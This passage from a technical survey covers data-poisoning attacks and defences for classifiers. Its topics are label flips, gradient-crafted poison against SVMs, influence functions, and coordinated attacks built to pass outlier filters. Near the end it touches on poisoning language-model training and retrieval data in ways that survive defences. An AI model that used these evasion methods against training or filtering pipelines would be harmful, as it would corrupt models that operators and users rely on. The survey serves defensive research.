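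FLORAL's advantage was much smaller on IMDB, a set of 50,000 film reviews that the classifiers sorted into positive and negative. With 40 per cent of the labels flipped, the language model RoBERTa reached an accuracy of 77.2 per cent. An ordinary SVM using RoBERTa's features reached 85.8 per cent and FLORAL 86.4 per cent, so most of the improvement over RoBERTa came from using an SVM. Neighbour relabelling fell to 70.6 per cent, perhaps because so many neighbours had false labels.

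FLORAL's simulated attacker flips points with large weights, whereas the 2011 attack mostly flips points with zero weight. Bal and colleagues report that FLORAL also helped against ALFA, the tilting attack, and Paudice and colleagues' greedy attack. But those attacks were designed for other classifiers, and Bal and colleagues acknowledge that the defence may work less well in other attack scenarios.

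*Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (May 2026) describes a defence with a similar gap. The defence trains several auxiliary models on the corrupted data and uses their disagreements to decide which examples to drop or how much weight to give the rest. It needs no clean data, but it assumes that the attacker chooses the flips before the defender trains the auxiliary models, and it has not been tested against an attacker who can see those models.

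The effect of flipped labels also depends on the learner. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), flipping 5 per cent of the labels in a set of handwritten digits reduced a linear SVM's accuracy by 2.75 percentage points. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, lost only 0.55 points.

### Counting the flips a prediction can survive

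For an SVM with equal weights, we can calculate exactly how many label flips are needed to reverse a prediction. Without an offset, the prediction for a new point t is the sign of Σᵢ yᵢK(xᵢ, t). The best attack first flips the labels that contribute most to the correct answer. In the four-group example, the sum for a new point at (1, 2) is 200, and each of the most useful flips reduces it by 10, so an attacker needs 21 flips to reverse the prediction.

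Mohgaonkar and colleagues use this argument to produce certificates, or proofs that no attacker with a given number of flips can change a prediction. An earlier method from *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) also works for larger values of C, but it must account for how each flip changes the weights. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, this limits it to a few hundred labelled points.

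Their own method can handle CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images, where it certified some correct predictions against up to 1,000 flips, or 2 per cent of the labels. It also covers neural networks, because an infinitely wide network trained in a certain way is equivalent to an SVM with a particular kernel. For real networks of finite width, the guarantee is only approximate. The small C that makes the calculation possible can also reduce accuracy on clean data. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends such guarantees to networks that learn from linked data, where the attacker may also change the links.

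### Using the correction on a stream

An operator who refits an SVM every week can apply the kernel correction or neighbour relabelling at each refit. Learning after every example is harder, because each new point can change the weights of all the others. The incremental SVM of 2001 can handle these updates and would need no changes to use the corrected matrix. But the matrix for 10,000 points has 100 million entries, so a long-running learner would have to discard old data. Recent poison would then have more influence.

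The value of m would also have to match the fraction of false labels among the points currently in memory. Suppose 10,000 labels arrive each day and the attacker supplies 200 false ones. Over the whole day, m is 0.02 and the correction factor is 0.92. If the SVM keeps only the latest 1,000 points and all 200 false labels arrive together, m is 0.2 and the factor should be 0.36. The operator could always prepare for the worst case and lose some accuracy, or keep estimating m from trusted labels, which would need constant renewal.

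Concept drift is a bigger problem for relabelling. When a type of message that used to be legitimate becomes spam, the first correct "spam" labels are surrounded by old "legitimate" ones. A neighbour vote will reverse them until the new labels are in the majority.

Some stream learners use a separate drift detector. When errors increase, it starts saving recent examples, then replaces the classifier with one trained on them. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) warn in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* that an attacker can imitate drift to make the system adapt to false data, or can slow its adaptation to a real change. With enough flipped labels, the attacker could trigger the replacement and supply much of the new classifier's training data. Korycki and Krawczyk propose a drift detector that learns what the current stream looks like and limits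 the influence of corrupted examples on its own training.

Research on label flips and SVMs has mostly used fixed training sets. Burkard and Lagesse (2017) wrote in *Analysis of Causative Attacks Against SVMs Learning from Data Streams* that nobody had yet examined such poisoning on a data stream, and that no measures existed for detecting it as it happened. *PACOL* (2023) reports that when a neural network learns a series of tasks, an attacker can damage what it learned from an earlier task by flipping labels in the data for a later one. Even randomly chosen flips were effective in that setting, although they do comparatively little to an SVM trained in one batch.

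## Crafted training points and support vector machines

An attacker who can only flip labels is limited to the features of existing examples, but one who can also choose the features can place a new training point wherever it will do the most damage. In their 2012 paper, Biggio and colleagues showed how to find such a point for an SVM.

### One optimisation inside another

The attacker knows the training data and has a separate validation set from the same source. The attacker picks a label yₐ for the new point, keeps it fixed, and then looks for the features xₐ that

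maximise L(xₐ) = Σₖ max(0, 1 − yₖ f(xₖ))

The sum is over the validation points, and f is the SVM trained on the original data plus (xₐ, yₐ). Each term is a hinge loss, the same quantity as the slack ξ in SVM training.

This is a bilevel optimisation, one optimisation problem inside another. To evaluate a single candidate for xₐ, the attacker must first solve the SVM's own training problem. In two dimensions the attacker could try every position on a fine grid, but a 784-pixel image has too many possible values for that. The attack therefore starts from one point and improves it by gradient ascent, repeatedly taking a small step in the direction that increases the validation loss fastest. To find this direction, the attacker has to know how moving the point changes the retrained SVM.

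### How the solution responds when the point moves

The answer comes from two conditions that every trained SVM satisfies: yᵢ f(xᵢ) = 1 for each margin support vector, and Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ = 0. If the attack point moves slightly, the weights and the offset b must change in a way that keeps these equations true. Write Δ for a small change and Qᵢⱼ for yᵢyⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ), as before. Then

Σⱼ Qᵢⱼ Δαⱼ + αₐ ΔQᵢₐ + yᵢ Δb = 0 for every margin support vector i

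Σⱼ yⱼ Δαⱼ = 0

where j runs over the margin support vectors. These are linear equations with exactly as many unknowns as equations, so the attacker can solve them without retraining. The same changes then give the new value of f at each validation point, and so the change in the loss.

Suppose an SVM has a straight boundary, no offset and C = 2, and its only clean training point is a positive one at (1, 0). That point has a weight of 1, and w = (1, 0). The attacker adds a negative point at (0.25, 0.5). After retraining, the clean point has a weight of 1.5 and the attack point has the maximum weight of 2, so

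w = 1.5 × (1, 0) − 2 × (0.25, 0.5) = (1, −1)

If the attacker moves the point a distance δ to the right, the point's contribution to the first component of w falls by 2δ. But the clean point must stay on the edge of the strip, so the clean point's weight rises by 2δ and cancels the change. If the attacker instead moves the point up by δ, the second component of w falls by 2δ and nothing offsets this change. The upward move raises the loss on a positive validation point at (1, 2) from 2 to 2 + 4δ, so the gradient points straight up.

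This holds only while each margin support vector, error support vector and reserve point stays in its category. In the example, the attack point reaches its own edge of the strip at a height of about 0.79 and becomes a margin support vector. Moving it higher then reduces its weight, and the boundary starts to tilt back. An attacker who moved the point from 0.5 to 1 in one step would expect the second component of w to be −2, but it would be only −1.25.

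Biggio and colleagues could not easily calculate the largest safe step, so they took many small steps of fixed length. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) describes the same fixed step. The starting point also matters because every term in the gradient is multiplied by the attack point's weight αₐ. If the point becomes a reserve point, its weight is zero, so the gradient is also zero and the attack stalls.

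The attack point enters the equations only through its kernel values K(xᵢ, xₐ), so the method works with any kernel that has a derivative. For a straight boundary, K is the dot product and its derivative is xᵢ. For the Gaussian or RBF kernel, a common choice for curved boundaries, the derivative is γK(xᵢ, xₐ)(xᵢ − xₐ), where γ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance, so training points far from the attack point have almost no effect on the gradient. With either kernel, the attacker changes the input features directly. Earlier attacks on kernel methods found the best point in the abstract space that the kernel defines, so the attacker still had to find an input that corresponded to it.

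### The incremental SVM is the attacker's tool

After each step, Biggio and colleagues updated the SVM solution with the online algorithm published in 2001 by Cauwenberghs and Poggio, in *Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning*. It adds one training point to a solved SVM as follows:

1. Give the new point a weight of zero. If it already lies beyond its edge of the strip, stop.
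2. Otherwise, raise its weight and adjust the margin support vectors so that all the earlier points still satisfy their conditions.
3. If an earlier point is about to change category, pause, update the lists of points and continue.
4. Stop when the new point reaches the edge of the strip or its weight reaches C.

The procedure gives the same solution as batch training. It can also run in reverse, lowering a point's weight to zero to remove the point from the model exactly. Cauwenberghs and Poggio called this unlearning.

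The victim in the 2012 paper trains in batch. A victim that used the incremental SVM and kept all its data would end up with the same model, whatever order the data arrived in, so a point crafted for the complete data set would do the same final damage. On a real stream, however, the attacker would have to craft the point before seeing later honest examples, which would change the solution. For larger data sets, Cauwenberghs and Poggio suggested discarding points that lie far beyond the margin. That could help an attacker, because if poison later moved the boundary into the area where those points had been, they could no longer hold it back.

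### One bad digit in a hundred

Biggio and colleagues first tested the attack on artificial two-dimensional data, with 25 training points and 500 validation points per class. To check it by brute force, they trained an SVM with the attack point at every position in a grid, mapped the resulting error, and compared the map with the attack's path. With an RBF kernel, the path ended at a local maximum of the loss, which also had the highest classification error in the area. With a linear kernel, the loss can keep growing as the point moves away, so the attack moved the point to a corner of the box they had set as a limit.

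They then trained an SVM with a straight boundary on MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits, to distinguish 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0. For each pair, they drew 100 training images and 500 validation images at random, and measured the final error on about 2,000 test images per digit. The attack copied an image from one class, gave it the other class's label, and then changed its pixels. The 7 labelled as a 1 gradually straightened at the bottom until it looked more like a 1.

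In the example runs, changing the pixels of one attack image among 101 training images raised the error from between 2 and 5 per cent to between 15 and 20 per cent. The starting figure already includes the effect of the image's flipped label. These runs were chosen for illustration and don't show how much damage a typical attack does. When Biggio and colleagues added several points, optimising them one after another, the average error grew steadily with the share of poisoned points. They attributed the wide variation between runs to the small training and validation sets.

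The small training set is probably another reason a single point could have such a large effect. A hundred images can constrain the boundary in at most 100 of the 784 possible directions. In the others, the attack point can tilt the boundary without any clean image counteracting it, like the upward move in the example above. An attacker would have much less freedom to tilt the boundary of a spam filter trained on 10,000 messages.

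### What the attacker must know and control

Biggio and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the training data. They call this assumption generally unrealistic and describe their results as a worst-case analysis. An attacker could collect similar data instead, but the attack point would then be optimal for a slightly different SVM.

Attacks that use crafted training points against support vector machines assume that the attacker chooses the label. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes, by contrast, worked with correct labels. A crafted point needs a label that contradicts at least some of its features, so a person who checks it may assign the other label. The attacker would then have to find features that both do damage and fool the labeller.

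Finally, the attacker may be unable to build a real object with the desired features. Any list of pixel values within the permitted range is an image. An e-mail filter, however, computes its features in several steps, and there may be no message that produces the ones the attacker wants. Kloft and Laskov had encountered the same problem with web requests.

The method nevertheless had a lasting effect on research. The committee that gave the paper its Test of Time Award called it one of the earliest and most impactful papers on poisoning, according to AIhub's *#ICML2022 Test of time award announced* (2022). Laskov's employer, the University of Liechtenstein, reports that the paper was ranked the most significant of the 244 presented at the 2012 conference.

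### Influence functions

In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) derived the same gradient by a different method. They used influence functions, a technique from 1970s statistics for estimating how a fitted model would change if one data point counted slightly more or less. They applied it to modern machine learning, mainly to explain predictions.

Let θ be the parameters that minimise the average loss over n training points. At the minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero. If a training point z gets a little extra weight, θ must shift to make the gradient zero again. Working out that shift, and its effect on the loss at a test point t, gives

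influence of z on t = −∇ℓ(t) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here ∇ℓ(z) determines the direction in which training on the point z moves the parameters. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and measures how sharply that loss rises as the parameters move in each direction. Removing z reduces its weight by 1/n, so the loss at t changes by about −1/n times the influence.

To find the effect of changing the features of z, the attacker replaces ∇ℓ(z) with the rate at which that gradient changes as the features change. Koh and Liang state that the resulting attack is mathematically equivalent to the 2012 one. Their version needs a loss with useful second derivatives, but the hinge loss has a corner exactly where the margin support vectors lie. Applied directly to an SVM, the formula greatly overestimated the effect of removing points. After Koh and Liang smoothed the corner,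 the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.95. The 2012 method avoids the problem by keeping an explicit list of the points at the corner.

Koh and Liang attacked an image classifier trained on 1,800 images to distinguish dogs from fish. It correctly classified 591 of 600 test images. For each of those 591, they looked for a change to a training image that would make the retrained classifier misclassify that test image. The change had to be so small that it disappeared when the pixels were rounded to their usual 256 levels. Altering one training image was enough for 57 per cent of the 591 test images, two for 77 per cent, and ten for all but one.

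Unlike the mislabelled or visibly distorted digits of 2012, the altered images kept their correct labels and looked normal. But the attacker had to know the target in advance and alter images already in the training set. The classifier was Inception, a large neural network, but Koh and Liang retrained only its last layer. This made it easier to analyse, because it amounts to training a simple linear classifier on fixed features. They found that the attack pushed training points in directions where the other data varied little, and they expected the attack to become harder with more training examples.

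### Poisoning a network by reversing its training

Both the SVM gradient and the influence formula assume that training has reached a minimum, but neural network training usually stops earlier. The Hessian is also a problem, since for p parameters it has p² entries and takes about p³ operations to invert. Koh and Liang used approximations that avoid constructing the full matrix, but these still rely on the conditions that hold at a minimum.

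Muñoz-González, Paudice, Biggio and colleagues (2017) removed that assumption in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*. Their method treats training as a fixed number of gradient descent steps. The attacker starts with the final parameters and undoes the updates one by one, calculating how a change in the poison point's features would have altered each update and, through it, the final validation loss. Adding up these effects gives the gradient. Because reversing the updates recovers the earlier parameters, the attacker doesn't need to store them all.

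Muñoz-González and colleagues tested the attack on spam and on ransomware, using 100 training examples for each. When poison made up 15 per cent of the spam training data, the error of two linear classifiers rose to as much as 30 per cent, and the error of a small neural network with ten hidden units reached 25 per cent. Poison crafted against one linear classifier worked about as well on the other but did less damage to the network. Poison crafted against the network did much less damage to the linear classifiers. An attacker who does not know the victim's algorithm may therefore still succeed, depending on which algorithm they use as a stand-in.

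They also attacked a linear classifier for all ten digits, trained on 1,000 images. Poison that made up less than 6 per cent of the training data almost doubled its error. Randomly flipping labels raised the error far less. The relative increase from the attack was still smaller than in the 2012 example runs, where a single point among 101 at least tripled the error. When the attack aimed only to make the classifier read 8s as 3s, less than 4 per cent poison raised the error on 8s from about 20 to 50 per cent.

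This method is closer to online learning than the 2012 attack is. An online learner is always partway through training, so an attacker has to follow each update to predict its behaviour.

### Ranking suspicious points

A defender can use the same derivative to choose which training points to check, by estimating how much removing each point would reduce the loss on clean reference data. RONI needs many small training runs to measure this, but influence functions need only one trained model. The defender calculates H⁻¹∇ℓ(t) once for the reference data and combines it with each training point's gradient. For an SVM, Cauwenberghs and Poggio's unlearning gives the exact effect of removing a point but takes more computation.

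Koh and Liang also tested a version that needs no clean data. It ranks each point by its influence on itself, an estimate of how much worse the model would fit that point without training on it. A falsely labelled point often scores highly because it conflicts with the other data. They flipped 10 per cent of the labels in a training set of 4,147 e-mails and simulated a person checking messages in order of influence. This repaired the data with fewer checks than going by highest loss or at random. However, the flips were random, and an adaptive attacker would try to craft points with low scores.

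A high influence score also does not prove an attack. In another experiment, Koh and Liang trained a model on the records of 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. They had removed most of the children from the data, leaving four, of whom three had been readmitted. Each of those four records had 30 to 40 times as much influence on the model's error for another child as the next most influential record. All four were genuine, but a filter that automatically deleted the most influential records would have deleted the only records of children. The first examples of a real change in a data stream could be similarly influential, which is a problem for later defences that apply influence to streams.

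Influence functions can also miss poison because they underestimate its effect. Suppose ten numbers have an average of 5 and one of them is 14. Removing the 14 lowers the average by exactly 1, but the influence estimate is 0.9. The estimate is the true change multiplied by 1 − h, where h is the point's leverage, a measure of how much the fit depends on that point. In this example h is one tenth. In ordinary linear regression the leverages add up to the number of parameters, so with 100 examples and 50 parameters the average leverage is one half, and influence functions predict only half of the change for a typical point.

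Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, correct for this by dividing each estimate by 1 − h. They compared rescaled and ordinary influence functions on five classification tasks involving images, sound and e-mail, removing between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the training data. Ordinary influence functions typically underestimated the effect of the removal, while the rescaled version closely matched the results of retraining. In a poisoning test, they added a mislabelled copy of a test image to the training set. The ordinary estimate understated the copy's harm, so a detector based on it could miss the copy.

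Both methods estimate a group's effect by adding up the effects of its members. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that rescaling is accurate when different examples mostly pull the model in unrelated directions. An attacker could violate that condition by sending many near-copies of one poison point, and removing any single copy would then change little.

### How well the estimates hold for deep networks

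Koh and Liang tested a small neural network that had not finished training and found a correlation of 0.86 between the predicted and actual effects of removing a training point. They measured the actual effects by removing each point and continuing training from the existing parameters. Retraining from scratch is a harder test, because the network may converge to a different solution.

*IMU* (2025) summarises a later study by Basu and colleagues, who found that influence functions often failed to predict the effects of retraining deep networks, and that their accuracy depended on the network's depth, width and regularisation. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) attributes much of the error to the derivation's assumptions that training has converged and that retraining starts from the final parameters.

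A newer method, described by Ilyas and Engstrom in *MAGIC* (2025), calculates the derivative through the entire training run, much as the back-gradient attack did. It predicts almost exactly how changing the training data would affect one particular run, with the starting parameters and the order of the data held fixed. A defender who has recorded the run can hold these fixed, but an attacker usually can't know them in advance. The training procedure also has to be smooth, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that the validity of the estimates depends on how the model is trained.

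Even an accurate estimate may not identify the examples a defender is looking for. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a certain fact or grammatical construction, then checked whether three approximate influence methods ranked those sentences highly. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the fact or construction. Someone investigating a poisoned model might similarly find text related to the error but miss the text that caused it.

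### Bagging

Another defence limits the influence of individual points without measuring it. Bagging trains many classifiers, each on a random sample of the training data, and combines their predictions. Grandvalet (2004), in *Bagging Equalizes Influence*, found that bagging evens out the influence of training examples. This improves predictions if the most influential examples are bad, but worsens predictions if those examples are good.

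Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2011) proposed bagging as a defence in *Bagging Classifiers for Fighting Poisoning Attacks in Adversarial Classification Tasks*, a year before the SVM attack appeared. They tested it on a widely used spam filter and a web intrusion detector, and called their preliminary results very promising.

Bagging normally draws as many examples for each classifier as the training set contains, with replacement, so a given point is missing from about 37 per cent of the samples. If one crafted point does all the damage, the classifiers trained on those samples are unaffected. But with ten poison points among 1,000, only about one sample in 23,000 is free of them. Drawing just 30 examples for each classifier leaves 74 per cent of the samples clean, although each classifier is then less accurate. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020)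 later derived a robustness certificate from the random sampling.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues based their proposal on treating poison points as a kind of outlier. They noted that bagging resists outliers better if it draws the most unusual examples less often. That should help against a crafted point that lies far from the honest data, as in the straight-boundary attack, where the point moved to the corner of its box. It would help less against Koh and Liang's altered images of dogs and fish if the defender looked only at the pixels, where the changes were less than 1 per cent of a typical image's distance from the centre of its class. In the network's features, the changes were about as large as the corresponding distance, so a defender who checked the features might still detect them.

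## Outlier filters against attackers who know the filter

A crafted point that changes a model a great deal often lies far from the honest data, so many defences clean a collected batch by removing its outliers. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang describe the usual procedure in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*:

1. Give every point a score for how unusual it is, using statistics computed from the batch itself.
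2. Set a threshold for each class, for example one that the most unusual 5 per cent of its points exceed.
3. Discard the points above the threshold and train on the rest.

The feasible set contains every example that would score below the filter's threshold, including examples that nobody has sent yet. An attacker who knows the filter can search this set for the most harmful examples.

### Spheres, slabs and other scores

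Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, analysed two simple filters. Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the centres (the averages) of the positive and negative classes. The sphere filter keeps a point x with a positive label if

‖x − μ₊‖ ≤ r

The slab filter keeps it if

|(x − μ₊)·(μ₊ − μ₋)| ≤ s

For a negative label, the two centres swap places. The sphere limits distance equally in every direction, while the slab limits it only along the line joining the centres.

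Suppose the positive centre is at (2, 0) and the negative centre is at (−2, 0), with r = 3 and s = 4. The centres are 4 apart, so the slab lets a positive point lie up to 1 to the left or right of its centre. A positive point at (−0.5, 0) passes the sphere filter but fails the slab filter, and one at (2, 4) does the opposite. A positive point at (1.2, 2.8) passes both, although it is almost 3 away from its centre. Real data have many more directions like the vertical one here, in which only the sphere restricts the attacker.

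Other filters use different scores. A nearest-neighbour filter scores each point by its distance to, for example, its fifth-nearest neighbour. A loss filter trains a model on the whole batch and discards the points that the model fits worst. A singular-vector filter, much like the PCA traffic detector, scores each point by the part of it that the data's few main directions can't reproduce. Unlike the voting micro-models, none of these filters uses a point's arrival time.

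### Attacks that ignore the filter

In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018), Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues designed a filter for systems that retrain from time to time. The defender checks a set of examples by hand and fits an outlier detector to each class. When a new batch arrives, the defender discards any example with a higher outlier score than, for example, 99 per cent of the hand-checked examples with the same label.

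They tested it against gradient attacks on a linear classifier, similar to the 2012 attack on SVMs. These are the average test errors for a filter that uses the distance to the fifth nearest trusted point:

| Data | No poison, no filter | 20% poison, no filter | 20% poison, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 11.2% | 19.5% | 11.4% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 3.7% | 39.1% | 7.0% |

A version that compared each point with only 20 randomly chosen trusted points needed much less computation and did about as well. But the attack was easy to filter because, as in the 2012 attack, its points only had to stay within the permitted range of each feature, so they could end up far from the clean data.

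Examples with flipped labels were harder to detect because their features came from real data. When randomly chosen examples with flipped labels made up 20 per cent of the spam data, the filter reduced the error only from 18.0 to 14.9 per cent. Paudice and colleagues concluded that more damaging attacks are easier to detect, and that future attacks should take detection into account.

The trusted sets were also as large as the training sets they protected, with 200 e-mails in one case and 800 digits in the other.

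### A bound on the worst attack

Testing more attacks can't rule out a better one, so Steinhardt and colleagues looked for an upper limit on the damage from any attack that passes a given filter. In their setting, the attacker sees n clean points and adds εn poison points from the feasible set. The defender then trains an SVM on all the points in one batch. Because ε is relative to the clean data, ε = 0.3 means that poison makes up about 23 per cent of the combined training set.

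The argument starts from the loss on the clean training data, which should be close to the test loss if there are enough data and the model is suitably regularised. Losses are never negative, so adding the loss on the poison can only increase the total. The worst test loss is therefore at most about

max over poison, min over θ, of (1/n) × (total loss of θ on clean and poisoned data)

This is a game in which the attacker picks the poison and the learner then picks the parameters θ. It becomes much easier to solve if the learner has to move first. The attacker then knows the model before choosing the poison, which can only help the attacker, so the answer is still an upper limit. Against a fixed model, the best attack puts every poison point at the one permitted position with the highest loss. The limit for that model is

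U(θ) = (average loss on clean data) + ε × (highest loss on any permitted point)

If some model has an average clean loss of 0.05 and a loss of at most 0.2 on any permitted point, then with ε = 0.3 no attack can push the loss above about 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.11. Every model gives a valid limit U, so the defender looks for the model with the lowest U.

Steinhardt and colleagues did this with an online learning algorithm. At each step, it finds the permitted point that the current model fits worst, then updates the model on the clean data and that point. The collected points form a candidate attack. The gap between the damage from that attack and the limit is at most the algorithm's average regret, which is how much its average loss exceeds that of the best fixed model in hindsight. With suitable settings, the average regret shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows. The online learner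 is only a tool for the calculation, like the incremental SVM in the 2012 attack.

The bound also assumes that the filter keeps the clean points that matter to the model, and that the loss is convex, which excludes neural networks. Calculating it requires the clean data, which a defender under attack does not have, so Steinhardt and colleagues present the bound as a way to assess a filter at the design stage.

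They first gave the defender the true class centres, which an attacker could not move, and combined the sphere and slab filters. With 30 per cent poison, the error stayed at or below 4 per cent against every attack they tried, both on the digits 1 and 7 and on Koh and Liang's images of dogs and fish. The bounds were 7 per cent for the digits and 10 per cent for the animal images.

The same kind of filter failed on film reviews from IMDB. Adding 750 poisoned reviews to a clean set of 25,000 (3 per cent) raised the test error from 12 to 23 per cent. The reviews contain 89,527 different words, most of which have little to do with whether the reviewer liked the film. Each irrelevant word gives the attacker another direction to use without moving the two classes further apart.

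### When the poison moves the centres

A real defender has to estimate the centres from the collected data, including the poison. In the earlier example, suppose each class has 100 clean points and the attacker adds 60 points with positive labels at (−1.2, 3.2). With the true centres, that position fails both filters by a wide margin. But the added points pull the positive centre from (2, 0) to

(100 × (2, 0) + 60 × (−1.2, 3.2)) / 160 = (0.8, 1.2)

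The poison is now about 2.8 from the positive centre, inside the sphere's radius of 3. The line between the centres has also tilted, so the slab score is 3.2, below the limit of 4. All 60 points pass, although they lie on the negative side of the original boundary.

Steinhardt and colleagues found the same effect in real data. With 30 per cent poison, the error rose from about 1 per cent on each data set to 40 per cent on the digits and 22 per cent on the dogs and fish. Both data sets remained safe with at most 5 per cent poison.

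The bound is weaker in this setting because each poison point affects which others are allowed. The attacker can no longer consider one position at a time, and a mixture of two permitted attacks may not be permitted, so the proof that the best attack comes close to the bound no longer applies. For the sphere and slab filters, Steinhardt and colleagues could still calculate approximate bounds, partly by random search, but without the same guarantee.

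### Coordinated attacks on five filters

Attackers rarely control 30 per cent of the data, but Koh, Steinhardt and Liang later showed that 3 per cent could be enough, even when the centres hardly moved. They tested the sphere, slab, loss, singular-vector and nearest-neighbour filters, each computed from the poisoned data and set to discard 5 per cent of each class. They counted an attack as successful only if it did substantial damage whichever filter the defender used.

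Their attacks treat the sphere and slab filters as constraints and search for the most harmful points that satisfy them. To pass the other filters, they mostly place the poison in a few tight groups. Those filters compute their scores from the poisoned data, so they compare each poisoned point with a population that includes the rest of the poison. In a tight group, each point has close neighbours. The model used by the loss filter is also more likely to fit the group, because fitting one point means fitting them all. The group can also become one of the main directions in the data, which leaves little of it outside those directions for the singular-vector filter to detect.

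Grouping poison points need not weaken an attack. For a two-class SVM and a fixed filter whose feasible set is convex for each class, Koh and colleagues proved that copies of two distinct points, one per class, can achieve whatever a more varied set can, without increasing the total number of poison points. Deleting exact duplicates wouldn't help much, because the attacker can add small random differences to the copies and keep the group almost as tight.

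These are the errors with 3 per cent poison after filtering. For spam and film reviews, the figure is for the filter that did best against the strongest attack:

| Data | Without poison | With poison, filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Enron spam | 2.9% | 23.7% |
| IMDB film reviews | 11.9% | 29.2% |
| Dogs and fish | 1.3% | about 8% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.7% | little change |

The sphere filter was essential because, without a limit on distance, even a small amount of poison could change the model arbitrarily. The slab filter reduced the error by a few percentage points, and the nearest-neighbour and singular-vector filters contributed almost nothing. None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tested got past the filters.

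The attacker in these tests knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. The fastest attack took 27 seconds to reach an error of 17 per cent on the spam data, so computing power was not much of an obstacle. Stronger regularisation generally increased the error when the defender relied on the sphere filter. It limits the effect of each point, but also makes it harder for the model to fit both the clean data and the poison.

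Koh and colleagues doubt that a better model of normal data would solve the problem. Suppose a class has 10,000 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. A typical honest point then lies about 100 from the centre. If an attacker puts 3 per cent poison at one such position, each poison point looks typical by itself, but together they move the centre by about 2.9, almost three times the standard deviation of the honest data in that direction. In one dimension, where a typical distance is 1, the same share of poison would move the centre by only 0.03.

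The SVM's loss function also contributes to the damage. The hinge loss has no upper limit, so one badly fitted point can count as much as many ordinary errors. If a learner could instead directly minimise its number of training errors, poison making up a fraction ε of the training data could add at most ε/(1 − ε) to its error on the clean training points, or about 3.1 percentage points when ε is 3 per cent. But this is computationally hard in general, and a bounded substitute for the hinge loss could leave the learner stuck at a poor solution.

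### Testing against an adaptive attacker

The nearest-neighbour filter performs very well in Paudice and colleagues' results but is nearly useless in Koh and colleagues'. One reason is that Paudice and colleagues measured distances only to trusted points, so a group of poison points could not make its own members look normal. Trusted statistics do not guarantee safety, though, since the film-review data remained vulnerable even when the defence used the true centres. The other reason is that Paudice and colleagues' attacker did not try to pass the filter. Success against a fixed attack is therefore weak evidence of success against an adaptive attacker, who can accept less damage per point to get more points through.

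Muñoz-González and Lupu, two of the authors of the 2018 detection study, later helped to build such an attack for regression. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, let the attacker maximise

α × (damage) − (1 − α) × (risk of detection)

where both quantities are scaled to be comparable. At α = 1 the attacker cares only about damage, and a lower α keeps the poison closer to the honest data. They tested three defences: TRIM, which repeatedly refits the model to the points it fits best; Huber regression, which gives large errors less weight; and SEVER, which looks for outliers among the points' gradients. The attacker did not know which defence was in use.

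At α = 0.1, most of the defences gave worse predictions than using no defence. They discarded honest points and kept much of the poison. Each stealthy point does less damage, but Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that an attacker who has found a flaw in one sensor can often compromise many identical ones with little extra effort. Their defence, BayesClean, rejects points according to how uncertain the model's predictions are. It does not need an estimate of the fraction of poisoned points, and it improved on the older defences when the attack was stealthy and that fraction was high.

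Other recent tests leave out adaptive attackers. *SAGE* (2026) describes a filter that compares training data with examples already verified as clean or poisoned. It does not claim to stop an attacker who knows the verified set, and leaves adaptive tests to future work. *TraceGuard* (2026) filters collections of images and text, and decides how much to remove without knowing what fraction is poisoned. This addresses a weakness of fixed quotas, since a filter that discards 5 per cent of the data can remove at most a quarter of the poison if 20 per cent is poisoned. *TraceGuard* suppressed various attacks across 19 configurations, but adaptive attacks and the removal of good data from clean collections remain problems.

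The share of poison removed can also be misleading. In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026), a filter for spoken commands removed more than 98 per cent of the poison in most scenarios and never more than 8 per cent of the clean data. But removing 99 per cent still left 54 poisoned recordings, and a few dozen were enough to raise the attack's success rate sharply. The number of points flagged is even less informative. *From Theory to Practice* (2025) reports that a singular-vector filter flagged 873 of 50,285 health posts meant as examples for a language model's prompt. The filter always flagged the top 2 per cent of scores, so it would have flagged a similar number in a clean collection.

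*Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) tested its filter against adaptive attacks, although the filter screens documents a language model retrieves when answering a question, not training data. Attacks designed to pass the filter succeeded up to 35 per cent of the time. They took about a thousand times as long to compute as ordinary attacks, and the attacker needed access to the model's internals and to the exact harmless documents.

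Some poison may be impossible to filter by inspecting the data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) poisoned language models' training data in a way that survived 11 defences, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. The attack worked even when the defender knew exactly how the poison had been inserted. Draganov and colleagues recommend also examining the model's internals and auditing it after training.

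### Retraining on each new batch

An operator who refits a model every week solves a new batch learning problem each time, so coordinated poison can defeat the filter at any refit. Keeping only recent data makes the attack easier, as it did with the earlier detectors, because messages that make up 3 per cent of one week's data are about 0.06 per cent of a year's.

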